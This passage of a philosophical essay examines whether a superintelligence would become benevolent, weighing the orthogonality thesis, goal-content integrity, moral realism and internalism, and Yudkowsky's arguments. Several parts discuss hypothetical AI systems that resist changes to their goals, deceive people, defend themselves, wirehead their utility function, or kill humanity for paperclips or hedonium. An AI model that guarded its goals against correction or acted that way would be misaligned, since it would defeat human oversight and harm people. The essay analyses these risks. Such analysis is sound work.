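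The remaining possibility is that the agent reflects on its goal but doesn't revise it, and Häggström explains how this could happen. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for "better", and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal.

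Bostrom calls this instrumental reason to keep one's final goals "goal-content integrity". It doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent drops whenever it finds a better means to its final goals.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their agent has a utility function u, which gives each history of events a number between 0 and 1, and it can replace u with any other function at any time. It scores a possible future like this:

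score = u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories up to each successive moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later moments less weight. Suppose the agent considers switching to a different function, v. It foresees that its future self would then choose actions that score well on v. Those actions can't score better on u than the ones it would choose if it kept u, and they will usually score worse. So the agent has nothing to gain from switching.

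The result depends on two features of the agent: it anticipates how a change would affect its later behavior, and it judges the future by the utility function it has now. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess player that lacks the second feature. It finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Because it judges each future moment by whatever function it will have then, it sees the replacement as a perfect score, whereas an agent that used its present function would see that the change would make it stop trying to win at chess.

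The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the condition that the utility function must not favor being changed. It also notes that some standard kinds of reinforcement learning produce agents that fail at least one of the conditions.

Goal-content integrity therefore depends on a system's design, not on intelligence as such. That is enough to support the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't show that the machines people build will keep their goals.

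A goal-preserving agent will still change its goal in unusual circumstances. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximizer refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that it would do so under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

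The maximizer ends up with a better goal, but not because of moral insight. It would have adopted the goal of destroying ecosystems just as readily for the same heap.

Bostrom lists other cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might simplify its goals to save storage. It might also have started with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. The promise-keeping case comes closest to ethics, but a machine that needs nobody's cooperation doesn't have that reason to change its goals.

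The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". He later concedes that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of the dispute. The theorem from Everitt and colleagues supports his answer by describing an agent that could change itself in any way but chooses not to, though the agent is idealized.

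*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, but she doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and is knowingly making sure it won't be.

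The critic seems right about anyone who cares whether the wall ends up blue. Southan answered that the paper claims only that dropping a goal wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, not that machines will do it. Even if that claim is correct, a machine that judges the future by its present goal will keep that goal. And a machine that drops its goal arbitrarily has no particular reason to become benevolent.

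### Why people revise their goals

Dung also replies to Müller and Cannon that a machine could excel at ethics and still want only paperclips. He gives the same reply to Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other.

Müller and Cannon anticipate a reply of this kind and doubt that moral insight can come without moral motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But a paperclip maximizer lacks only *moral* motivation and is still strongly motivated to make paperclips.

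An obvious objection to Dung is that humans regularly reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive for food for the sake of something they care about more, and it is hard to believe that they care about it only as a means to eating and breathing.

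Dung also suggests that if training sets a machine's final goals through a process separate from its reasoning, intelligence and goals could be orthogonal in machines even if they aren't in humans. This suggestion is more promising, because the orthogonality thesis doesn't require that human minds be able to hold every goal.

Another, simpler explanation of how people revise their goals is that they have many at once. Bostrom observes that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and that these goals can be inconsistent. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it, because they already want to be the kind of person who loves someone for their own sake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set. Keeping a goal can likewise serve that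 goal but not the whole set. A man who wants both money and friends may give up his greed because it is driving his friends away.

On this account, reflection can make people kinder when they already care about something that favors kindness. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no other goal that could give it a reason to change. If a machine has several goals, reflection might make it more or less benevolent, depending on what those goals are.

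Häggström has a less flattering explanation, that people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want. He thinks the nearest human equivalent of a paperclip maximizer is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. He also reports Armstrong's suggestion of picturing a machine's goals as moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. There might be many places to settle, a few, only one, or none. Reflection would guarantee benevolence only if every machine settled on a benevolent goal, and the fact that people revise their goals doesn't show that.

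### A machine that has to learn what it wants

Goal-content integrity assumes that the machine has a definite goal to protect. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers a machine that is still working out what its goal is. Even "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometers long, or paperclips in a simulated world. Most importantly for humans, it doesn't specify whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody is left to clip paper with it. Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn the answers.

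But it seems impossible to learn a final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, then the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume.

Petersen tries to escape it by appealing to coherence, which means fitting one's beliefs, goals and plans together while leaving all of them open to revision. For example, a machine would have to give up a goal that both demands and prohibits tiny paperclips. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide learning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. Coherence might describe what happens to Scrooge, who seems to acquire better final goals when he comes to value warmth over money.

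Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good, and Petersen acknowledges the objection that Caligula could pursue maximum suffering with perfect coherence. He bases his argument for ethics on personal identity. He starts with Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified on the day and try to cancel, so she has to force her future self to go through with it, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

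For software, it may be unclear who those future selves are. A program can copy itself, swap memories and redesign its own mind. Bostrom suggests it might make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. Petersen extends the threads backward to the machine's designers. They aimed the machine at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so it should consult their intentions when working out what its goal is. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on an office supply store, the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

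Häggström's mechanism works less well against this argument, because a machine that is still learning its goal may accept changes to it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* also warns that goal preservation may fail when a machine learns its utility function.

Hume's dilemma is harder to escape. Petersen's main example of a coherence reasoner is a proposed design that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one, according to a "value criterion". That criterion seems to act as a final goal, and Petersen admits that how to specify it is a mystery. The demand for coherence doesn't determine whether it should refer to the wishes of all humanity or only to those of the paperclip company's chairman.

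Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation also applies here. A machine could know exactly what its designers intended and not care, much as people often know what their parents hoped for them without feeling bound by it. Petersen could answer that a machine still forming its goals has none of its own to weigh against its designers' goals. But that doesn't give it a reason to weigh everyone's goals impartially, since it could settle every conflict in its owner's favor and still be coherent.

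Petersen also concedes that a machine might not need to learn a simple goal. Someone could define a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size. If that goal were enough to drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He presents the argument as devil's advocacy and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%.

### What a dangerous machine needs

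If "real intelligence" is defined to include examining one's goals and giving up the bad ones, then a paperclip maximizer isn't really intelligent, and the claim that real intelligence leads to better goals is true by definition. But the machine would still be able to design factories, deceive people and defend itself. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense because that sense is the most useful for predicting what a system would do. He warns that a system could fail to meet richer standards of reason and still be very powerful.

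The richer definition is reassuring only if a machine needs that kind of intelligence to be dangerous. Müller and Cannon argue that it does, because a machine able to look beyond the chessboard should also be able to question the goal of winning. Their own example of the general suggests otherwise. She decides which battles matter and may even accept defeat in one, but she does so to win the war, and she can do this brilliantly without ever asking whether the war is just.

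Müller and Cannon say that they may well be wrong somewhere. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, although they wouldn't call it a superintelligence. Dung adds that an AI could overpower humanity just by surpassing people in some strategically important areas. The richer definition would protect people only if ethics were one of those areas or inseparable from them.

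## "Moral truth moves whoever knows it"

If learning the moral truth moved the learner to act on it, ethics would be inseparable from the rest of a machine's intelligence. A paperclip maximizer could not become a brilliant reasoner and keep maximizing paperclips. It would eventually learn that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, and that knowledge would be enough to stop it.

Häggström calls the package of views behind this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he accepts that it would defeat most of his own argument that a superintelligence would go on making paperclips. He also remarks on how friendly such a universe would be, since its laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tries to make things objectively better.

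### Five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. Every superintelligence would know them (moral knowability).
3. Whoever knows them has some motivation to act on them (motivational internalism).
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation outweighs any motive that conflicts with it.
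5. The moral truths tell a superintelligence to promote the good of others, humans included, for its own sake, and to let humanity survive.

It follows that every superintelligence is benevolent. A paperclip maximizer, for example, knows the moral truth that it should promote people's good and not kill them. Knowing this gives it some motivation to comply, and that motivation is stronger than its desire for paperclips, so it complies. The reasoning doesn't depend on the machine's original goal, so it also applies to a machine that started out wanting revenge or more digits of pi.

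The argument needs all five premises. There might be no moral truths, or a machine might excel at engineering and never discover them. It might know that murder is wrong and not care, or care a little but murder anyway because it cares more about making paperclips. Or the right thing to do might be to kill everyone, in which case a machine that did the right thing would kill us.

People who offer the argument usually mention only realism, knowability and internalism. Häggström uses an unusually demanding version of internalism, on which an agent that knows the moral truth is *compelled* to act on it. This version already includes the premise that the moral motive outweighs any competing motives. He treats whether morality favors human survival as a separate question. He also calls knowability "moral cognitivism", which can mislead, because philosophers normally use that term for the view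 that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false.

Moral realism alone doesn't imply that an intelligent machine would be benevolent. Häggström's Go-playing machine cares about Go, so it could know that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and do it anyway. If the Ten Commandments were the objectively true morality, it would be more plausible that the machine would refrain, but only if it could learn that they were true and this knowledge motivated it to follow them.

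### Why the thesis is no answer

If all five premises are true, the orthogonality thesis is false, so citing the thesis against them begs the question. Häggström concedes this circularity in his answer to Lindenfors, because the Tall Order implies that no superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

Goal-content integrity runs into the same problem, because it assumes that the paperclip maximizer has only paperclips to judge a change by. If knowing the moral truth is itself a motive, the machine acquires a rival standard before it has decided anything. Fewer paperclips would still count against changing, but morality would count for more. In Armstrong's picture of goals that move around until they settle, the thesis lets them settle almost anywhere, whereas the Tall Order has them all settle in one place. (There could be several places if morality leaves some choices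 tied.)

The thesis still has the advantage, because some of the evidence for it doesn't presuppose it. AIXI, for example, would pursue reward whatever it knew about right and wrong. It would be a counterexample to the Tall Order whether it never learned the moral truths or learned them and went on collecting reward. A defender of the Tall Order can deny that AIXI is a superintelligence, or reply again that real machines may be different. But the defender must then explain what makes a real machine respond to moral truth, given that its builders could be trying to approximate AIXI.

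### Which kind of internalism?

The argument depends largely on internalism, which philosophers hold in several versions. Dung defines the strong version as the claim that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason to do it or is motivated to do it. Only the claim about motivation bears on what a machine will do, because a machine might have a reason to spare people and ignore it.

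Conditional internalism is weaker because it connects judgment to motivation only in people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. It allows for a severely depressed man who judges that he ought to visit his sick brother but feels no motivation to go. On defeasible versions, a moral judgment brings some motivation, but other motives can override it. Someone can sincerely believe that they ought to give money to charity and feel motivated to do so, but spend it on a sofa instead.

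None of these versions of internalism is strong enough to support the argument for benevolence. Conditional internalism applies only to agents that meet a condition such as psychological normality, which a paperclip maximizer does not seem to meet. Defeasible internalism allows a strong enough desire for paperclips to outweigh a moral motive. Suppose the wrongness of killing a person deters a machine as much as losing a thousand paperclips would, but killing that person would let it make a million more. The machine has a moral motive and kills anyway. Even strong internalism allows this, because it guarantees some moral motivation without specifying how much.

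Practical rationality is the most promising condition for rescuing the argument, since a superintelligence should be rational if anything is. But "rational" is ambiguous. If it means being good at finding means to one's ends, a superintelligence certainly qualifies, though it is hard to see why that skill should make anyone care about morality. If it means responding properly to every reason there is, including moral reasons, then rational agents will be moral. But the argument was supposed to establish that every superintelligence is rational in this second sense, so it cannot assume this.

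Externalists deny that moral judgment necessarily motivates at all. In their view, people act on their moral judgments because they also want to do what is right, or want something else that morality happens to serve. A machine could then know all of ethics and lack the wish to be good. If its builders supplied the wish, its goodness would come from them and not from its intelligence. Yudkowsky attacks internalism differently, claiming that no argument could persuade every possible mind.

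### How many philosophers accept the premises

Realism and internalism are both respectable views. In 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers completed a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and its *Survey Results* are the best evidence of how popular the two views are. Dung gives the survey's figures for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. The percentages include everyone who accepts a view or leans toward it.

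| View | All who answered | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62% | 65% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26% | 26% |
| Motivational internalism | 41% | 41% |
| Motivational externalism | 39% | 45% |

Philosophers were less sure of themselves about motivation than about realism. Only 66 of the 1,785 skipped the realism question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, compared with 356 for the question about motivation. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, which breaks down the answers to that question, shows that another 12% of those who answered were undecided and 6% found it too unclear. Internalism has also lost ground. In comparable departments, its share fell from 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020, while externalism rose from 30% to 33%. (These shares are lower than those in the table partly because they count people who skipped the question.)

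The argument depends on both realism and internalism, and we can't tell from the totals how many people hold both. If the two views were unrelated, about a quarter of respondents would, but the totals are compatible with anything from roughly 3% to 41%. Dung thinks being a realist clearly makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist, in which case the true share is below a quarter. Some of the internalists surely had a conditional or defeasible version in mind, which is too weak for the argument.

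The survey had no question about whether people can know moral truths, though Dung says that few philosophers today defend skepticism about this. Among respondents, 69% favored "cognitivism", but in the ordinary sense of the word, not Häggström's.

So the argument's premises are each popular, but probably few philosophers would accept all of them. This is only weak evidence that they are not all true. Someone who finds each premise merely plausible could instead say that benevolence is likely, which is a different claim from saying that intelligence implies it.

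### Bostrom's ways of keeping the thesis

Bostrom anticipated the argument in 2012 and noted that David Hume's theory of motivation would block it. Hume thought that no belief, even one about what would be good to do, can move anyone without a desire. His theory may also explain why realists incline toward externalism. If moral judgments are beliefs about facts, and beliefs can't motivate by themselves, moral judgments can't either.

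But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on it. He suggests several ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- A machine might have other desires that are strong enough to override the motivating belief.
- It might be as intelligent as one likes without ever acquiring such beliefs.
- Its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.
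- It might plan impeccably but lack some other faculty, one that full rationality requires or that an agent needs in order to fully comprehend moral facts.

A blog commentary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), finds much of this too quick, including the appeal to overriding desires. It argues that a moral belief gives its holder a decisive reason to act, so if such beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly. However, a decisive reason need not produce a decisive motive. Many people believe they have decisive reason to quit smoking and still smoke. Bostrom also needs only one possible machine whose desire for paperclips is stronger than the motivation from its moral beliefs, and it is hard to see what would limit how strongly a machine can want something.

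The commentary also questions whether a machine could be highly intelligent and lack the relevant beliefs, because intelligence seems to include having accurate beliefs. That is surely right about the beliefs a machine uses to predict and plan, but moral truths may not be among them. A machine that knows how people will react to a murder can plan around their reaction without deciding whether murder is wrong.

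Bostrom's suggestion is less convincing for a machine that surpasses people in every domain, including ethics. But if humans are bad enough at ethics, even a machine that is far better at it could still get many moral truths wrong.

The alien design is the weakest of Bostrom's suggestions. He says it would help if someone could build such a mind with the motivation to pursue any given goal. As the commentary points out, this does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis.

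The argument from a missing faculty is more useful, because Bostrom can grant that there are moral facts, that every fully rational agent comprehends them, and that comprehending them is enough to motivate, and still say that a machine needn't be fully rational to plan extremely well. The commentary calls a similar move of his, about Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, a "dubious definitional game". It suggests that anyone with great skill at planning probably couldn't sustain that indifference. But people have studied the example for decades without finding a planning error that the man must make if he doesn't care about future Tuesdays.

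### The goals that a blind spot rules out

Bostrom's defenses still leave the agent with a blind spot, so it will do badly at any goal that requires seeing what it misses. The man who ignores future Tuesdays could be excellent at planning bridges. But if his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would plan terribly, because he would keep booking his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, if a machine can't comprehend moral facts, it may not be able to act very intelligently in pursuing goals that require comprehending them.

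Those goals might include the ones people worry about most. Suppose moral truths shape human behavior so deeply that nobody can predict people well without understanding those truths. People would fight a machine that tried to turn them into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict their actions. It would therefore have to understand the moral truths, and on the realist's assumptions this would move it to leave people alone. A superintelligence could still pursue a goal like counting sand on an empty beach, but not one that required outwitting humanity. The thesis would then be false for a large part of the range of goals, including most of the dangerous ones.

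This objection works against the missing faculty and the missing beliefs. It doesn't work against the overriding desires, because a machine could understand the moral truths and still want paperclips more. It also doesn't cover harms that people notice too late to resist, or a machine so powerful that resistance makes no difference.

A more basic problem is that predicting people requires knowing what they *believe* is right. A historian can work out when the Aztecs would have held a sacrifice without believing that any god wanted one. If human moral beliefs tend to follow the moral truth, then knowing the truth might be a useful shortcut, especially for predicting how people will judge something new. But a machine could also predict those judgments by modeling how people think.

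### The amoralist

Dung grants strong internalism, which makes his position harder to defend. He then argues that this view doesn't have the consequence optimists want, and his argument depends on the case of amoralists.

An amoralist understands morality very well in theory but is unmoved by it. A professor of moral philosophy, for example, might publish excellent papers and give her friends wise advice about their dilemmas, yet never feel any inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Psychopaths may be real examples.

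Externalists treat amoralists as counterexamples to internalism. Strong internalists usually accept that someone like the professor can exist but deny that she makes genuine moral judgments. They may say that when she calls lying wrong, she uses "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly what other people call wrong, or that she lacks full competence with moral words. On either account, her judgments fail to qualify because they don't motivate her, not because she lacks intelligence.

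Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and doesn't predict how a clever agent will behave. Similarly, defining a true friend as someone who would never betray a friend doesn't make anyone's actual friends more loyal. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

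His reply exposes an ambiguity in the word "know", which the five premises use twice. In one sense, someone knows the moral truths if they can say which acts are wrong, and why, in any case that comes up. A superintelligence might well know them in this sense, but so does the professor, and she isn't moved. In a richer sense, a person knows that killing is wrong only if the knowledge moves them. Knowledge of this kind guarantees motivation, but the premise that every superintelligence has it is then much harder to defend. Müller and Cannon argued that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, and this case for benevolence seems to use "know" in two senses as well.

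### Does the amoralist miss a fact?

Moral realists have an answer that Dung doesn't discuss. If it is a fact that killing is wrong, and the amoralist machine doesn't genuinely judge that killing is wrong, then the machine doesn't know that fact. Most children do, so the machine is not superior to people in every domain and is not a superintelligence in the full sense. The premise in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, also supports this answer.

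This answer is consistent, but it is hard to say what the machine is missing. It can identify every wrong act, explain what makes it wrong, and find the mistakes in anyone else's reasoning. If it lacks some further fact, that gap hasn't caused any wrong answers. A chemist born without a sense of smell is in a similar position. She may well be missing something about sour milk, but she can still identify it with a laboratory test and avoid drinking it.

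Refusing to call the machine a superintelligence would make it no less capable, as with the richer definition of intelligence. The realist has to argue that missing the moral fact makes a machine worse at something it needs. One possible argument is that only agents who care about cruelty can recognize it in unfamiliar cases. Another is Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other, which might make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

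According to Dung, part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Yet Dung also uses psychopaths as possible examples of people who understand morality but don't care about it. If their understanding is impaired, they are poor examples of amoralists and better evidence for Railton. Even then, they would only show how the two kinds of learning are connected in human brains. A machine might learn to recognize cruelty from the judgments of people who care about it, without caring itself, and Railton doesn't claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral.

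### If the moral truth is bad for humans

Suppose that every superintelligence does know the moral truth and act on it. Whether people survive then depends on what the moral truth is.

Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that everyone should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that acted on this view would try to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone for the raw material. It would give each person's pleasure the same weight as any other pleasure, and conclude that their atoms could produce far more of it in another form.

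Pleasure isn't essential to the example. Any morality that tells agents to maximize the total of something will recommend replacing humans if another use of the same matter produces more of it. A morality based on rights, such as Gewirth's, would presumably forbid this. Philosophers are far from agreed about which kind is correct. In the PhilPapers survey, 31% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Another 32% favored deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 37% favored virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

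*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* raises a different worry that very intelligent agents might converge on nihilism. If there are no moral truths and intelligence makes this more obvious, then a superintelligence with perfectly accurate views about morality could do almost anything.

Müller and Cannon admit that objective morality might prescribe human extinction, but say that this would undermine the spirit of talking about existential *risk*. Dung similarly thinks that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. They have a point, since someone who wants only that the machine do the right thing would have no reason to object. But most people who are reassured by the idea that a superintelligence would be good also hope to survive.

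Häggström recounts a compromise suggested in Bostrom's book. Humanity could let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium and keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. The preserve would take up only about one galaxy in a hundred billion, and most people would gladly accept this. A machine that always did what hedonistic utilitarianism requires would reject it, because a galaxy's worth of hedonium is an enormous amount of pleasure to give up. People could secure the preserve only if they could choose the machine's values, which is impossible if the Tall Order is true.

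## No argument persuades every possible mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind wouldn't accept it. A machine that learns the moral truth by reasoning has to be convinced by some argument or evidence, and he denies that builders can count on this. He is arguing against the hope that nobody needs to program morality into an AI because any sufficiently advanced mind will work it out. He counts himself in 1996 among the people who held a milder version of this hope.

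He has two arguments for the claim that need separate treatment because one is much better than the other. One is based on the number of possible minds, and the other on how to build a mind that disagrees.

### Counting minds

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers every mind whose design fits into a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible strings of that length. All human minds fit into a tiny dot in this space, and two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. A claim that all these minds do something has an enormous number of chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does has just as many chances to be true. "Every mind would accept this argument" is a claim about all of them, so it looks almost certain to be false.

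To see what the count takes for granted, suppose there are N minds and each has an independent probability p of rejecting the argument. Then

P(every mind accepts) = (1 − p)^N

With N this large, the result is practically zero even if p is one in a trillion, but it is 1 if p is exactly zero, however large N is. This reasoning works only if minds have some chance of rejecting the argument, which anyone who believes in a universally compelling argument denies.

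In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a reader objected that a statement can have a trillion chances to be false and still be true. Every number from one to a trillion is positive, for example, because of what those numbers are. Perhaps every mind would likewise accept certain arguments because of what a mind is.

Some claims about all minds are certainly true. In Kornai's example, no mind can square the circle, however many possible minds there are. The proof wouldn't persuade every mind, since a deluded one could still believe it had succeeded. But the example shows that pointing to the number of possible minds doesn't answer someone who has, or hopes to find, a proof about all of them.

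In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky says that somewhere in the space is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". Because this claim covers only logically consistent properties, the size of the space can't settle whether it is logically consistent for a mind to be superintelligent and unmoved by the moral truth.

The count is more useful as a warning about universal claims. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later entry on an explanatory wiki, says only that a universal claim about all AIs is "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one. That is good advice for anyone whose only evidence for a universal claim is that they can't imagine a mind that would disagree.

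### A machine built to disagree

Yudkowsky's other argument in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* relies on physics rather than numbers. A mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event. Suppose a machine has a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts some argument. Someone could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor. Just as the transistor is about to output +3 volts, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. No law of physics forbids this second machine, which receives the same argument and doesn't accept it.

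People who insist that the argument would convince this machine too seem to be imagining a little blue woman who appears without anyone having built her in and strangles the grey man because the argument is so compelling. One reader asked what would happen if the blue woman had a legitimate cause. A builder could include her, but Yudkowsky's point holds as long as it is possible to build one machine without her.

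This construction produces a dissenter directly, so it doesn't need to assume that every mind has some chance of dissenting. But the dissenter may barely qualify as a mind. The argument may have convinced the machine, with the grey man only stopping it from saying so, like tape over someone's mouth. Another reader imagined an uploaded human mind wired to a device that resets it whenever anyone asks whether the sky is blue, and would call the upload a mind but consider the device external to it.

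A builder could get around this by moving the trapdoor deeper, to where the machine stores its conclusions, so that this conclusion never affects a later thought or action. The machine would then reject the argument in every way that affects its behavior, but for no reason. The same trick would produce a machine that doesn't believe rain exists, so the result seems more like a damaged mind than one with an unusual opinion.

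### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thinks this surprises people because they imagine a ghost inside the machine, with a core of reasonableness that any valid argument will reach. They think of programming an AI as giving instructions to a servant, who might reject them as unreasonable. But an AI consists of its code, so there is no separate servant to judge the instructions. Designers could make an AI that reviews its own code and objects to parts of it, but they would have designed the reviewer too, and other designers could give it different standards.

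One reader, a moral realist, suggested giving an AI plenty of knowledge about what people consider right and wrong, then letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run while making that judgment, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that if people already knew the code, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are. The reader added that other code might write it, influenced by data from the world, in a chain that led back to a programmer in a way no human could follow.

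That is a fair answer, since a machine can use a standard that nobody understands. But it doesn't show that every machine would arrive at the same standard. A chain that began with a different program might lead to a different standard.

According to Yudkowsky, removing every assumption from a mind to avoid this dependence on design would leave a rock rather than an ideal student who starts from nothing and accepts only what reason requires.

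### The tortoise

He explains why in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), with the help of a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland* and also a logician. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
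- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks for D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the tortoise grants that too. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise tells him there are several million to come.

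The tortoise won't use modus ponens, the rule that lets one conclude Y from "X" and "if X then Y". Achilles keeps adding the rule as another premise, but more premises don't help if the tortoise never draws a conclusion from them. Yudkowsky calls what the tortoise lacks a "dynamic", meaning something a mind does rather than something it believes. When a reader objected that the tortoise could demand a further dynamic telling it to run the original one, Yudkowsky replied that dynamics do things rather than say things.

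Philosophers have drawn similar lessons. *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can logic move the mind?", 2010) sides with the tortoise and holds that no rule of reasoning or conduct can by itself move a mind. *Constructivism and particularism* distinguishes recognizing that modus ponens is valid from reasoning with it. It cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's analogy that knowledge is like having a map and the ability to act is like being able to use one.

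Yudkowsky applies the point to morality with an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. By modus ponens it can conclude that pulling this toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing, because acting also requires a process that turns "this is fuzzle" into movement. Persuading the mind that acting on fuzzle judgments is itself fuzzle won't help, because that only adds another belief, as C did in Achilles's argument with the Tortoise.

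One reader objected that "fuzzle", as *Created Already In Motion* describes it, just means "what I choose to do", because minds send everything they choose to their action systems, whether or not it is moral. An internalist could add that a mind without the dynamic that turns "fuzzle" judgments into action hasn't made a real moral judgment. That changes only how we describe the amoralist, who still doesn't pull the toddler off the tracks.

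The dialogue is also compatible with the view that intelligence implies benevolence. Nobody can argue the tortoise into using modus ponens, yet every capable reasoner uses it, because reasoning without it is hopeless. If every mind that can plan likewise had to care about suffering, no superintelligence would need to be persuaded to care. Carroll's regress shows that a mind must already have some dispositions before any argument can affect it, but not which dispositions an intelligent mind could lack.

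### Mathematics and science

The construction isn't specific to ethics. A builder could also put the grey man behind the belief that seven is prime or that the Earth orbits the Sun.

In an example from Yudkowsky, a mind draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. It applies Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, and puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind sees the same draws and puts the chance at 2/7. Both updated correctly by Bayes's rule, but they began with different assumptions about the barrel.

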